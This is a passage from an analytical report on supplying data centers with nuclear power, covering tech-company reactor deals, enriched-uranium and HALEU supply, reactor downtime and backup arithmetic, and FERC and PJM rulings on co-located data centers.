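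| Google and Elementl | 1.8 GW by 2035 | For preparing three sites | No, and no design chosen | No |
| Amazon, X-energy and Energy Northwest | 320 MW in the mid-2030s, perhaps 1 GW later | Amazon has invested in X-energy and funded early studies | Not for this site; the same design has a permit in Texas | No |
| Meta and TerraPower | Two reactors as early as 2032, up to 2.8 GW by 2035 | Undisclosed | Not for Meta's reactors; the same design has a permit in Wyoming | Only in Wyoming |
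| Meta and Oklo | 1.2 GW by 2034 | Undisclosed | No | No |

Only the first 50 megawatts, less than 1% of the planned capacity, have a site, a construction permit and a buyer for the electricity. Microsoft has no contract for a new reactor and said in 2024 that it did not intend to own power plants. Nvidia's investment arm has bought a stake in TerraPower.

Some announcements are much less certain than these. *New nuclear plan could deliver up to 6 GW of power* (Walter, 2026) describes a non-binding plan by NANO Nuclear and Tillman Global Holdings for at least 6 gigawatts by 2040, using 15-megawatt reactors. Reaching 6 gigawatts would take 400 of these reactors.

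TerraPower's plant at Kemmerer will show whether Meta's larger plan is realistic. The company announced the official start of construction in April 2026 and chose 12 equipment suppliers in August. In September its lead contractor, Bechtel, left before the main phase of construction, after the two companies failed to agree on terms. Bechtel is staying to finish a separate building for testing and handling sodium (World Nuclear News, *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project*, 2026). TerraPower says it can still deliver power in 2031 (Bleizeffer, *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates' Natrium nuclear power plant project*, 2026). By mid-October it had not named a replacement, and the town's plans to house the workers were on hold. In 2020 DOE hoped to have the reactor running by 2027 at the latest. A fuel shortage caused some of the delay.

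### Are the plans real?

Skeptics say most of these plans will never produce electricity. Langabeer and Ramana (2026) point out in *Data centers powered by next-gen nuclear?* that Amazon promised only to pay for the first feasibility work in Washington State, in return for the right to buy the power, and can withdraw if the price is too high. They also cite a study in which 175 of 180 nuclear projects went over their original budgets and schedules. Russia's first floating plant with small reactors took 13 years to build instead of 3, and China's twin gas-cooled reactors took more than twice the promised 50 months.

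The Australian Conservation Foundation similarly argues, in a report that Green summarizes, that "plans" to finance reactors are not secure funding. Langabeer and Ramana also call the deals greenwashing meant to distract from the companies' much larger use of fossil fuels.

The skeptics are right that technology companies have invested far less in reactors than in data centers. Large technology companies will spend more than $700 billion on data centers in 2026, according to Pendleton and Schuessler. X-energy's funding rounds in 2024 and 2025, in which Amazon was one of several investors, raised about $700 million, a thousandth of that. Two reactors at Vogtle's full cost would take 5% of one year's data-center spending, so the companies could afford a large plant. But they are already borrowing heavily to build data centers and have chosen to buy nuclear power without taking on the construction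 risk.

The greenwashing accusation is harder to prove, because a company can want both good publicity and reliable power. Langabeer and Ramana also wrote in July that no small modular reactor was under construction in the United States. That is correct only if one excludes Kemmerer, which is slightly too large to count as a small modular reactor but uses the kind of new design they criticize.

Developers answer that the first reactor is always the hardest, and that factories will make later copies faster and cheaper. They often describe this with a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time the number of units doubles. At 10%, the 32nd reactor would cost

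0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 59%

of the first, because going from 1 to 32 takes five doublings. TerraPower hopes to produce up to six reactors a year by the mid-2030s. Even at that rate, it would take more than five years to make 32.

The evidence so far is mixed:

- Vogtle 4 took as long to build as Vogtle 3, though both suffered from the same bankruptcy and pandemic.
- China has cut its building times by repeating designs, but with large reactors that crews build mostly on site.
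- France standardized its reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, and its later ones still cost more than its early ones.
- In Ontario, a utility is building the first of four BWRX-300 reactors. It expects to pay 6.1 billion Canadian dollars for the first, excluding shared facilities, and an average of 4.4 billion for the other three. These are estimates, and no unit is finished.

Building reactors repeatedly probably saves money, but only if companies keep the design fixed and order enough copies in a row. Breakthrough Journal's *America's Nuclear Order Book Is Large and Growing*, an analysis by supporters of nuclear power, identifies 74 gigawatts of planned or possible reactors in the United States. Nearly 60 gigawatts of this consists only of broad agreements and targets, and many of the early-stage plans have no identified buyer. The list also includes many different designs, which suits a variety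 of customers but leaves fewer orders for each factory. Manufacturers need firm orders before they can build factories, but buyers are waiting for the lower prices that only factory production could bring.

### The environmental cost of waiting

An efficient gas plant emits about 0.37 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. If gas supplied the reference plant's annual output, it would emit

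8.06 million megawatt-hours × 0.37 ≈ 3.0 million tons a year,

plus the warming effect of any natural gas that leaked on the way. Vogtle's two reactors were each about seven years late. If gas replaced all their missing output, the delay added about 47 million tons.

American developers planned to add 43.4 gigawatts of solar farms, 24 gigawatts of batteries and up to 11.8 gigawatts of wind in 2026, but only 6.3 gigawatts of gas (Pendleton and Schuessler). These plants serve everyone on the grid, including data centers. But gas is catching up. Utilities' long-term plans include about 100 gigawatts of new gas plants by 2035, and Microsoft, Amazon and other companies have sought or received permits to burn gas at their own data centers. In Georgia, where Vogtle is, regulators approved up to 6 gigawatts of gas in December 2025, though one departing commissioner would have preferred more nuclear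 power.

So gas would replace only part of a delayed reactor's output. If it replaced 40%, roughly the share of added demand that the IEA expects gas and coal to meet until 2030, a one-year delay to the reference plant would add about 1.2 million tons of carbon dioxide, compared with 3 million if gas replaced all of it. The total would be higher if coal supplied some of that 40%.

Critics of nuclear power say that renewables and batteries could fill the gap without gas. Matching the reference plant's yearly output would take about 3.7 gigawatts of solar panels, and the solar farms planned for 2026 alone would generate almost 12 times as much as the plant. According to Green, the IEA expects nearly 4,800 gigawatts of new renewable capacity worldwide from 2026 to 2031. Green doubts that small reactors will add even 1 gigawatt in that time.

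Supplying a data center around the clock is harder. The IEA puts the cost of using batteries to shift electricity to a later time at just under $100 per megawatt-hour. If two-thirds of the solar power had to pass through batteries, that would add about $65 to the average megawatt-hour. With solar power at $50, the total would be about $115, compared with $90 to $160 just to repay the cost of a new reactor in the earlier examples. Solar power with batteries is competitive on price and much quicker to build. During long cloudy periods, the data center would still need electricity from wind, distant power plants or gas. If gas supplied 15% of the electricity, emissions would be about 0.45 million tons a year.

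The delay does the most damage if companies build gas plants as a temporary measure and then keep running them. A gas plant can run for 30 years or more, and one with the reference plant's output would emit about 90 million tons in 30 years. A technology company with a contract for a reactor in 2035 can reduce this risk by paying for wind, solar and batteries now and by agreeing in advance when its gas generators will close.

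## Is there enough enriched uranium for the new reactors?

Restarted reactors and new large ones should be able to get enough enriched uranium into the mid-2030s. Most of the advanced reactors that technology companies have chosen need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), and the United States has so far produced only about 1.3 tons of uranium in that form. From 2028, a ban on Russian imports will also tighten the supply of ordinary fuel.

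### From the mine to the reactor

Mills sell uranium as yellowcake, an oxide powder. A conversion plant turns it into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas at about 56°C, so centrifuges can spin it. Fluorine has only one natural isotope, so any difference in weight between molecules of the gas comes from the uranium. After enrichment, a fabrication plant turns the gas into solid fuel and seals it in metal tubes.

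| Step | Who controls the capacity |
|---|---|
| Mining | Kazakhstan is the largest producer, followed by Canada |
| Conversion | A few plants in Canada, France, the United States, Russia and China |
| Enrichment | Russia's Rosatom has more than 40%; Urenco, France's Orano and a Chinese state company have most of the rest |
| Fabrication | Three companies make ordinary fuel in the United States; most advanced reactors need new factories |

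American reactor owners can buy uranium from several friendly countries. In 2025 Canada supplied 32% of their uranium, Kazakhstan 28% and Australia 15%, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026). American mines more than doubled their output that year, to 534 tons (World Nuclear News' *US uranium production up again* (2026)), but that would supply fewer than three reference plants.

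Russia supplied 26% of the enrichment that American reactor owners bought in 2025, more than any other country. The United States supplied 23%. The only large American enrichment plant is in New Mexico and belongs to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company.

### How much enrichment a reactor needs

A kilogram of 4.5% fuel takes about 9.2 kilograms of natural uranium if the remainder, called tails, contains 0.25% uranium-235. For any enrichment, the amount is

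(product − tails) ÷ (natural − tails),

where each term is a percentage of uranium-235.

The industry measures the effort in separative work units (SWUs), which depend on both how much uranium a plant processes and how far it separates the isotopes. For one kilogram of product,

SWUs = V(product) + tails weight × V(tails) − feed weight × V(natural),

where V(x) = (1 − 2x) × ln((1 − x) ÷ x) and x is the uranium-235 share as a fraction. For 4.5% fuel and for HALEU at 19.75%, close to its upper limit, this gives

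4.5%: 2.78 + 8.2 × 5.96 − 9.2 × 4.87 ≈ 6.9 SWUs

19.75%: 0.85 + 41.3 × 5.96 − 42.3 × 4.87 ≈ 41 SWUs.

A kilogram of such HALEU therefore takes about 42 kilograms of natural uranium and six times the enrichment work of ordinary fuel. But advanced reactors get more energy from each kilogram of fuel, which offsets much of the difference. For 1 gigawatt of each design, the table uses the fuel weights from Kim and colleagues' study of reactor waste and the enrichments their figures imply.

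| Design | Enrichment | Fuel per year | Natural uranium per year | SWUs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large reactor | 4.5% | 20 tons | 185 tons | 137,000 |
| Natrium | about 16.5% | 5.5 tons | 195 tons | 185,000 |
| Xe-100 | about 15.5% | 5 tons | 165 tons | 156,000 |

At average 2025 prices, the reference plant's uranium would cost about $28 million a year and its enrichment $15 million, or half a cent per kilowatt-hour in total. Both prices could double without deterring a technology company, so the main question is whether anyone has the capacity to make the fuel.

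Enriching uranium to 4.5% takes about three-quarters of the work needed to make 19.75% HALEU. Plants that make ordinary enriched uranium can therefore do most of this work, and a smaller specialized plant can do the rest.

### The ban on Russian uranium

The *Prohibiting Russian Uranium Imports Act* (2024) bans imports of Russian enriched uranium from August 2024 through 2040. The energy secretary can waive the ban if a reactor or nuclear company has no other viable source, or if the imports are in the national interest. Waivers can cover at most about 464 tons in 2026 and 459 tons in 2027, and all must end by January 1, 2028.

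Reactor owners have used the waivers heavily. They bought 3.28 million SWUs from Russia in 2025, and Russia's share of their purchases was up from 17% a decade earlier, according to nuclear-news' *Kremlin Still Key for US Atomic Power Despite Looming Import Ban* (2026), which reposts a Bloomberg report. The Russian SWUs are enough for about 24 reference plants, or roughly a quarter of American nuclear capacity.

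Russia could also end the trade first, which would make the waivers useless (Morgan Lewis, 2024, *Congress Passes Legislation to Ban Imports of Russian Uranium*). Russia restricted exports to the United States in November 2024 but has kept licensing some shipments. Extending the waivers past 2027 would take a new law, and Congress has shown little willingness to help Russian exporters. In September 2026 it passed a bill allowing tariffs of up to 100% on countries that buy large amounts of Russian oil and gas (Yadav, 2026, *Trump's Big Move Amid 100% Tariff Bill*).

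Western companies are adding enrichment capacity, but only part of it will be ready by 2028. Urenco is installing another 700,000 SWUs a year in New Mexico by early 2027, about a fifth of what Russia supplied in 2025. It also plans to expand the site by about half. Orano is adding 2.5 million SWUs a year in France, starting in 2028.

Stocks will help cover the gap. At the end of 2025, American companies owned uranium equivalent to 170 million pounds of yellowcake, about four times what went into reactors that year. Some of this is still natural uranium, which would need enrichment before use.

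Enrichers can also save work by using more natural uranium. If they leave 0.35% uranium-235 in the tails instead of 0.25%, a kilogram of 4.5% fuel takes 5.7 SWUs, or 17% less work, but requires 11.5 kilograms of natural uranium. American reactor owners bought 12.7 million SWUs in 2025, according to S&P Global. Saving 17% of that would free 2.1 million SWUs, nearly two-thirds of the Russian supply.

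But they would then need 25% more natural uranium, which other buyers also want. In The Northern Miner's *Europe's Russian uranium reliance grows, Sprott says*, the investment firm Sprott expects European utilities to compete for non-Russian supplies as they replace Russian material, and says much of Kazakhstan's output is already committed to China, Russia and India. American reactor owners have so far contracted for less than half of the uranium they may need through 2035.

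### Restarts and large reactors

The three American restarts would need about 310,000 SWUs a year, less than 3% of what reactor owners bought in 2025. They use ordinary fuel, and Palisades already has its first load, so fuel is not holding them up.

Twenty reference plants would need about 2.7 million SWUs a year, or 22% of the 2025 purchases. Each plant's first fuel load would take roughly three years' worth of enrichment, so demand would be higher while companies were opening reactors. The planned expansions could probably cover this and much of the lost Russian supply, provided they finish on time and European buyers don't take most of the output. Enrichment companies can add centrifuges in stages while a large reactor is under construction, and the reactor usually takes longer to build.

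Fuel for the Trump administration's goal of 300 more gigawatts would be much harder to supply. If the new reactors were like the reference plant, they would need 41 million SWUs a year, more than three times what American reactor owners buy now. They would also need about 55,000 tons of natural uranium a year, nearly as much as all the world's mines now produce. New mines often take ten years or more to open, so at that scale fuel supply could limit large reactors too.

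### How much HALEU exists

Centrus Energy has made nearly all the new HALEU in the United States, using 16 linked centrifuges in Piketon, Ohio. By mid-June 2026 it had produced more than 1,900 kilograms, according to Nuclear News' *DOE contract boosts Centrus's HALEU goals as Urenco continues LEU expansion* (2026). This is the weight of the uranium hexafluoride, about two-thirds of which is uranium (about 1.3 tons).

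The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Centrus finalizes HALEU contract with the Department of Energy* (2026) questions whether Centrus made the last 900 kilograms of high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). Centrus says it finished them in June, a year after the first 900. The company's claim is plausible, since its centrifuges had a planned output of 900 kilograms a year.

Either way, the amount is small compared with what the planned reactors need. At the rate in the table, TerraPower's 345-megawatt plant in Wyoming would use about 1.9 tons of uranium a year, so all of Centrus's HALEU would refuel it for eight months. Fully loaded, the four reactors at X-energy's planned Texas plant would together hold about 880,000 fuel pebbles with 7 grams of uranium each, or 6.2 tons.

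DOE is paying for expansion with part of the $2.72 billion that the ban on Russian uranium imports released for American enrichment (Orrick's *Prohibiting Russian Uranium Imports Act Unlocks $2.72 Billion for U.S. Uranium Market* (2024)). Centrus has a $900 million contract, which gives DOE options to buy up to $170 million of HALEU. The company plans to make 12 tons a year, twice its earlier target. It shipped the first new centrifuge to Piketon in October 2026 and expects the first new capacity in 2029, according to World Nuclear News' *Centrus ships first centrifuge for Piketon plant expansion* (2026). DOE also awarded $900 million each to General Matter, which plans to make HALEU in Kentucky, and Orano, for ordinary enriched uranium. Urenco is building a HALEU plant in Britain for up to 10 tons a year from about 2031.

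### What the data-center reactors would need

Google, Amazon and Meta have agreements covering about 6.6 gigawatts of new American reactors. About 4.8 gigawatts of that would come from TerraPower, Oklo, Kairos Power and X-energy, whose designs all use HALEU. These reactors would need about 25 tons of uranium a year, at 5 to 5.5 tons per gigawatt.

Filling all the cores for the first time would take much more, about 90 tons if every design needed as much per gigawatt as the Xe-100. Oklo's small fast reactors may need more. If the IEA's 20 gigawatts of new reactors for data centers all used HALEU, refueling alone would take 100 to 110 tons a year.

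If Centrus's planned 12 tons also refers to uranium hexafluoride, it contains about 8 tons of uranium, enough to refuel 1.5 gigawatts of Natrium reactors. The British plant could add several tons. The planned supply could fuel a few early projects, but probably not all 4.8 gigawatts by 2035, especially since military and research reactors also need HALEU.

Banks won't lend to reactor developers until they have a fuel supply, but enrichment companies want firm orders before they build capacity. Recent agreements are starting to ease this problem. Centrus agreed in June 2026 to supply enriched uranium for up to five Oklo plants from 2029, according to World Nuclear News' *Centrus, Oklo HALEU agreement to support reactor deployment* (2026). At 75 megawatts each, five plants would provide less than a third of the 1.2 gigawatts that Oklo plans for Meta. In August Centrus also agreed to enrich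 uranium for X-energy's reactors (World Nuclear News' *X-Energy and Centrus sign HALEU supply agreement* (2026)).

Even so, Centrus still focuses mainly on ordinary fuel, which makes up the vast majority of its enrichment orders, though some of that fuel will become feed for HALEU. Its chief executive, Amir Vexler, said in November that reactor developers were making stronger commitments but had not given the company reason to expand sooner (Hupp (2026), in *What Centrus Energy (LEU) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*).

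DOE can supply some HALEU faster by diluting weapons uranium. One ton at 90% uranium-235, mixed with natural uranium, makes

(90 − 0.711) ÷ (19.75 − 0.711) ≈ 4.7 tons of HALEU.

The department has promised HALEU from its own stocks to several developers, including TerraPower and Kairos. It also has a few tons of HALEU recovered from an old experimental reactor's spent fuel. These sources can start the first reactors, but the government has a limited stock of weapons uranium and also needs it for naval reactors.

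### The weapons risk

HALEU enriched to 19.75% has already had about 91% of the enrichment work needed to reach 90%, a typical level for weapons. Ordinary 4.5% fuel has had about 70%. A government with a large stock of HALEU could therefore make weapons uranium faster and with fewer centrifuges than one starting from ordinary fuel.

Kemp, Lyman and three colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that a country could make a bomb directly from about a ton or less of HALEU, and that power reactors should use uranium enriched to about 12% or less. The fuel for Natrium and the Xe-100 would exceed that limit. The danger is small at a guarded American plant but larger if companies export these reactors widely, as several hope to do.

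### TerraPower's delay in Wyoming

TerraPower planned to buy its first load of fuel from Russia, the only country then selling HALEU commercially. It dropped that plan after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That December it said the lack of HALEU would delay the plant by at least two years, from 2028 to 2030. Centrus did not deliver its first 20 kilograms until late 2023.

A lack of fuel clearly delayed TerraPower's plans, but it may not account for the full two-year delay. The company applied for its construction permit in March 2024 and received it two years later, so opening the plant in 2028 would have been difficult even with fuel. The current target is 2031, and TerraPower still has to find a new lead contractor. Extra HALEU would probably not make the first plant open sooner now. It could matter more for the reactors planned for Meta, which would need fuel at about the same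 time as several other projects.

TerraPower has since arranged other supplies, including one from ASP Isotopes, which plans to build an enrichment plant in South Africa. TerraPower also needs a factory to turn the enriched uranium into metal fuel. X-energy is building its own factory in Tennessee to make its coated grains and pebbles. A delay at either factory could hold up a reactor even if there were plenty of HALEU.

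### Designs that use ordinary fuel

The BWRX-300, NuScale's reactor and Holtec's small reactor all use conventional fuel with less than 5% uranium-235, as does the large AP1000. Terrestrial Energy's molten-salt reactor, an advanced design, is also designed to use uranium enriched to less than 5%, but its liquid fuel would need a new production line.

Buyers of small light-water reactors give up the higher efficiency of hotter designs such as Natrium and the Xe-100. Fast reactors such as Natrium can't simply switch to ordinary fuel, because fast neutrons are less likely to cause fission, so the core needs a higher share of uranium-235 to keep the chain reaction going. Google and Elementl have not picked a design for the 1.8 gigawatts they are planning. If they chose a light-water reactor, they would not have to compete for HALEU.

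## Can a reactor supply a data center directly and without interruption?

A single reactor cannot supply a data center without interruption, because it has to stop for refueling and sometimes stops unexpectedly. The reference plant would be off for about 700 hours a year, and the grid or other generators would have to supply the data center during that time. Building the data center beside the plant, known as co-location, does not remove the need for backup. Since 2024, American regulators, utilities and technology companies have been arguing over how much a co-located data center should pay for the grid.

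### The hours a reactor is off

The reference plant delivers 92% of its maximum output over a year. If it either runs at full power or not at all, it is off for

8,760 hours × 0.08 ≈ 700 hours a year.

Most of this downtime is for refueling. A 33-day stop every 18 months takes up 6% of the time, or an average of about 525 hours a year. The other 2%, about 175 hours a year, is for breakdowns and repairs. In a year with a refueling stop, the plant would be off for about 970 hours.

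Refueling stops are easier to cover than unplanned shutdowns, called trips, because the operator schedules them years ahead. In a trip, control rods drop into the core and the plant loses all its output within seconds. American reactors average less than one trip a year, but restarting can take days. One reason is xenon-135, a decay product that absorbs neutrons. It builds up for roughly ten hours after a shutdown, and late in a fuel cycle it can prevent a restart for a day or more.

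Faulty equipment can keep a reactor offline for much longer. Howland (2026), in *PSEG Power plans 200-MW nuclear uprate as company eyes data center deals*, reports that one reactor at the Salem plant in New Jersey faced an extended outage because of degraded equipment while the plant's co-owner was looking for data-center customers.

Suppose that a data center draws a constant 1,000 megawatts from the reference plant. Batteries could not realistically carry it through a refueling stop, which would take

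1 gigawatt × 33 days × 24 hours ≈ 790 gigawatt-hours.

That is about eight times the capacity of all the batteries American developers planned to add in 2026, assuming each can run for four hours. Gas plants could supply the power instead, but running them for 700 hours a year would emit about 260,000 tons of carbon dioxide. Flexible computing would help only a little, because cutting demand in 1% of hours, as the IEA suggests, would cover 88 of the 700 hours.

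A large grid can cover the gap more cheaply because its reactors do not all refuel at once, and it already keeps reserves for the sudden loss of a big plant. Owners usually schedule refueling for spring and fall, when demand is low. But data centers draw nearly the same power all year, which makes those seasons harder to manage, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026). PJM operates the grid for Washington, D.C., and 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois.

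A company that relies on the grid in this way can still match its yearly consumption with nuclear power. Over a year, the reference plant generates enough electricity for a data center that draws a constant 920 megawatts. The plant sends its extra 80 megawatts to the grid while it runs, and the data center draws the same amount of energy from the grid during the 700 hours when the plant is shut down.

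### How many spare reactors would it take?

Several small reactors rarely all stop together, so a site could try to provide its own backup. Suppose that a 1,000-megawatt data center uses 100-megawatt reactors, each available 92% of the time and independent of the others. It needs at least ten running. If it has n reactors, the chance that exactly k are running is

(number of ways to choose k from n) × 0.92^k × 0.08^(n − k).

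Adding the results for every k from 10 to n gives the chance of full power.

| Reactors built | Chance of full power | Hours a year below full power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.4% | 4,950 |
| 11 | 78.2% | 1,910 |
| 12 | 93.5% | 570 |
| 13 | 98.4% | 140 |
| 14 | 99.6% | 31 |
| 15 | 99.93% | 6 |
| 16 | 99.99% | 1 |

The site would need 15 reactors, or 50% spare capacity, to reach 99.9% availability. With only ten, it would be short of power more than half the time, though usually by just one or two reactors' output. Two reference plants, with 100% spare capacity, would both be off for 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of the year, or 56 hours.

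Operators can reduce power shortages by refueling one reactor at a time. If one of 14 is refueling and each of the other 13 has a 2% chance of being broken, the site lacks enough power for less than an hour a year. X-energy's Xe-100 would add and remove fuel pebbles while running, so it should need fewer long shutdowns.

These figures are optimistic because identical reactors can share a fault. In 2022 EDF had about a dozen French reactors shut down to check for or repair cracks in similar pipes. A drought or a regulator's order could also stop every reactor at a site. Spare reactors would also be expensive. With 14 reactors, the site would produce on average nearly 290 megawatts more than it needed. Selling that surplus would require a grid connection, which could provide the backup instead of the spare reactors.

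### Swings in demand

Data-center demand is mostly steady over hours and days. Araiinejad and Nair (2026) describe it as a good match for nuclear power for this reason in *Nuclear fusion for AI*. But demand can also change sharply within seconds. In AI training, thousands of chips often compute together and then pause together to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls at the same time.

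A modern light-water reactor can change its output by up to about 5% of full power per minute, or 50 megawatts per minute for the reference plant. American operators usually change it more slowly or not at all. Rapid changes strain the fuel and the metal tubes that hold it.

Suppose that a training site alternates between 1,000 and 500 megawatts every five seconds. The reactor could supply the average, 750 megawatts, while a battery absorbed or supplied the difference. In each five-second phase, the battery would handle

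250 megawatts × 5 seconds ÷ 3,600 ≈ 0.35 megawatt-hours.

The battery has to deliver this energy at 250 megawatts, but the amount is very small, so batteries can smooth the swings much more easily than they can cover a refueling stop. Operators can also keep chips busy with useless calculations during the pauses, but this wastes electricity.

Training can pause for longer and resume from a saved copy, but Araiinejad and Nair say companies avoid this because it is costly. They cite trials at Google in which ordinary data centers cut their demand by 10–20% without disrupting services.

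TerraPower's Natrium plant would handle slower changes in demand by storing heat in molten salt. The company plans for the plant to raise its electrical output from 345 to 500 megawatts for more than five hours while the reactor runs steadily.

Data centers can also disconnect from the grid entirely. On July 22, 2026, nearly 3.9 gigawatts of data centers in PJM's region switched to their own generators after a routine disturbance, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). That is almost the output of four reference plants, and the loss of demand affected voltage and frequency across the eastern grid. In November PJM proposed rules that would require data centers to stay connected through such disturbances. A reactor wired only to a data center would lose its entire load if this happened. It would have to send its steam around the turbine straight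 to the condenser, and it might shut down automatically.

### A simulated data center with its own reactor

*Dynamic Stability Assessment of Grid-Connected Data Centers Powered by Small Modular Reactors* (Badakhshan, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) simulates how a small reactor and a battery would affect a data center during grid faults. The simulated data center has a peak demand of 60 megawatts, including cooling, and is connected to a standard test grid with 118 connection points.

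The researchers modeled a week of demand in five-minute steps, using records of processor use at Google. They assumed idle servers draw half as much power as fully busy ones. For each step, they calculated the normal state of the grid, then simulated a random fault, such as the loss of a power line or a generator. They compared a data center that relied on the grid alone with one that also had 60 megawatts of local supply from the reactor and battery.

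The model reactor responds to changes in the grid's frequency, which falls when demand exceeds supply. Its response follows

change in output = −(change in frequency) ÷ m,

where m, the droop, sets how strongly the plant reacts. Under a common setting of 5%, a fall of 0.06 hertz on a 60-hertz grid makes a 60-megawatt plant raise its output by 1.2 megawatts. In the study, m increases with the plant's load, so the response weakens as the reactor approaches its limit. A separate limit on the rate of change protects the fuel from overheating. The battery reacts almost instantly, both to the current frequency error and to the error accumulated over time.

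With the reactor and battery, voltage and frequency changed less during faults and returned to normal faster. The result is plausible, but the paper does not quantify the improvement. The researchers added the reactor and battery together, so the comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from the battery alone. They plan to test different battery sizes.

The simulation covered only part of the problem of uninterrupted supply. It tested faults on the grid but did not test the loss of the data center's own reactor, and its five-minute data cannot capture the second-by-second swings in power demand from AI training.

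### Amazon and Talen at Susquehanna

A data center normally takes electricity from the grid and helps pay for the grid through transmission charges. A data center co-located with a power plant can instead connect on the plant's side of the meter. The meter then records only the electricity the plant sends to the grid, so the data center may avoid most of those charges.

The best-known dispute over this arrangement concerns Susquehanna, a two-reactor plant of about 2.5 gigawatts in Pennsylvania. In March 2024 its main owner, Talen Energy, sold Amazon a neighboring data-center campus for $650 million and agreed to supply the campus with up to 960 megawatts. The plant's grid agreement allowed 300 megawatts of co-located demand, and PJM asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to raise the limit to 480.

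Two utility companies, Exelon and American Electric Power, objected that this would shift up to $140 million a year in transmission costs onto other customers. If the roughly 67 million people in PJM's region shared that cost equally, each would pay about $2 a year, but many data centers were likely to want the same terms.

FERC rejected the change by 2 votes to 1 in November 2024. The majority found that PJM had not shown why Susquehanna needed terms that differed from PJM's standard agreement, but did not rule against co-location in general. Willie Phillips, FERC's chairman at the time, dissented, warning that the decision could harm reliability and national security. FERC upheld its decision in April 2025.

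FERC's rejection didn't stop Amazon from buying Susquehanna's electricity. In June 2025, Talen and Amazon restructured the deal so that the power would go through the grid and Amazon would pay transmission charges. Talen agreed to supply up to 1,920 megawatts, twice as much as in the original deal, through 2042 for about $18 billion. The companies planned to switch to this arrangement in spring 2026 and reach the full amount by 2032. Talen Energy's *Talen Signs 750 MW Long-Term Capacity Agreement* (2026) shows that Talen was still counting on the Amazon contract in November 2026.

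### The arguments over co-location

Supporters of co-location mainly value its speed. Delays in connecting to PJM's grid have led large customers to prefer it, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. A data center beside a reactor can use the plant's existing lines and may need few new ones. If it also agrees to cut its demand when the reactor stops, PJM doesn't have to build enough lines and power plants to serve it at all times.

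Critics object that co-location takes existing clean power away from other customers. PJM's capacity auction for 2027–2028, in which it pays power plants to be available, fell 6.6 gigawatts short of its reliability requirement (FERC, 2026). The 1,920 megawatts in Amazon's contract equal 29% of that gap. If gas plants replaced all of that nuclear power for Susquehanna's former customers, they would emit about 5.7 million tons of carbon dioxide a year.

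This objection is correct about supply, but it applies equally to Amazon's current contract. A new data center adds the same demand to the region whether it stands beside a reactor or 200 kilometers away, unless it brings new generation or uses less power when supply is short. Contracts that add nuclear output do increase supply. Google and Amazon signed agreements with Constellation in the autumn of 2026 that support almost 1.1 gigawatts of expansions (Walton, 2026, *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*). That is about a sixth of PJM's shortfall.

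Whether the objection about transmission costs applies depends on how a data center connects to the grid. FERC found that subtracting on-site generation from a customer's demand shifts costs onto other customers, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Establish New Rules and Guidelines for Co-Located Load*. A data center that expects the grid to take over when its reactor trips needs the same lines as any other customer of its size, and should pay for them even if it rarely uses them. A data center that physically cannot draw more than a small amount of power from the grid has a fair claim to pay less.

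### FERC's new rules

In December 2025, FERC largely adopted this principle in its *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings*. It told PJM to offer co-located customers several kinds of grid service. The table applies these services to a 1,000-megawatt data center beside the reference plant.

| Service | What it can draw from the grid | When the reactor stops |
|---|---|---|
| Full network service | All 1,000 MW | It runs normally |
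| Interim network service | Up to 1,000 MW, but PJM can interrupt it until grid upgrades are finished | It runs unless PJM cuts it off |
| Firm contract for 200 MW | Never more than 200 MW | It uses 200 MW and its own backup, or cuts its demand |
| Non-firm contract | An agreed amount when the grid has room, or none | It may have to rely entirely on its own backup |

The interim service could save the most time, because without it a data center would probably have to wait for every necessary grid upgrade, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. To serve a co-located data center, an existing power plant still has to pay for any resulting grid upgrades, and it cannot withdraw its capacity from the grid until they are in service (JD Supra).

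In June 2026 FERC upheld most of the order and added details, described in National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). Customers with limited service must install equipment that stops them from drawing too much power. PJM will end that service if a customer fails a second time to cut demand when instructed. Customers must also pay for some services, such as keeping frequency stable, based on their full demand, including the part the reactor supplies. With some exceptions, they can use on-site generation to offset at most 50 megawatts of the demand that determines their ordinary transmission charges.

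A data center and its power plant can also disconnect from PJM entirely. That would be difficult with an existing large reactor, because NRC rules require outside power for its safety systems. NuScale's design has an exemption because its safety systems can cool the reactor without electricity.

On the same day in June, FERC ordered PJM and the five other regional grid operators it regulates to justify or change their rules for large customers. For PJM, FERC (2026) suggested counting new sites with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts as large customers. Consumer advocates from five states said the PJM order failed to settle who pays for grid upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

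FERC paused PJM's case until November 16 so that PJM could prepare a proposal (FERC, 2026). In October, FERC rejected most of a separate PJM plan that would have cut power to large customers that lacked matching new generation. The agency said the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

| Issue | Status in early December 2026 |
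|---|---|
| Susquehanna's original expansion | Rejected; Amazon now has a contract for power through the grid |
| New services for co-located customers | Approved in outline; PJM proposed starting in June 2029, and FERC urged it to consider an earlier date |
| PJM's plan to cut power to large customers | Mostly rejected in October |
| PJM's new rules for connecting large customers | Filed on November 16; awaiting FERC's decision |
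| Rules to keep data centers connected during disturbances | Filed on November 16; awaiting FERC's decision |

### The wait for a grid connection

New power plants also have to wait to connect to the grid. The grid operator studies whether a plant would overload lines or equipment, and the developer generally pays for any upgrades the plant requires. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, American power projects completed in 2023 typically took about five years from connection request to operation, including construction.

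PJM studies projects in groups, so missing a deadline can mean a long wait. Oklo said its 750-megawatt project in Virginia, which combines several technologies, would be delayed at least 18 months if it missed the current group. FERC rejected the company's request to reinstate it (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project*).

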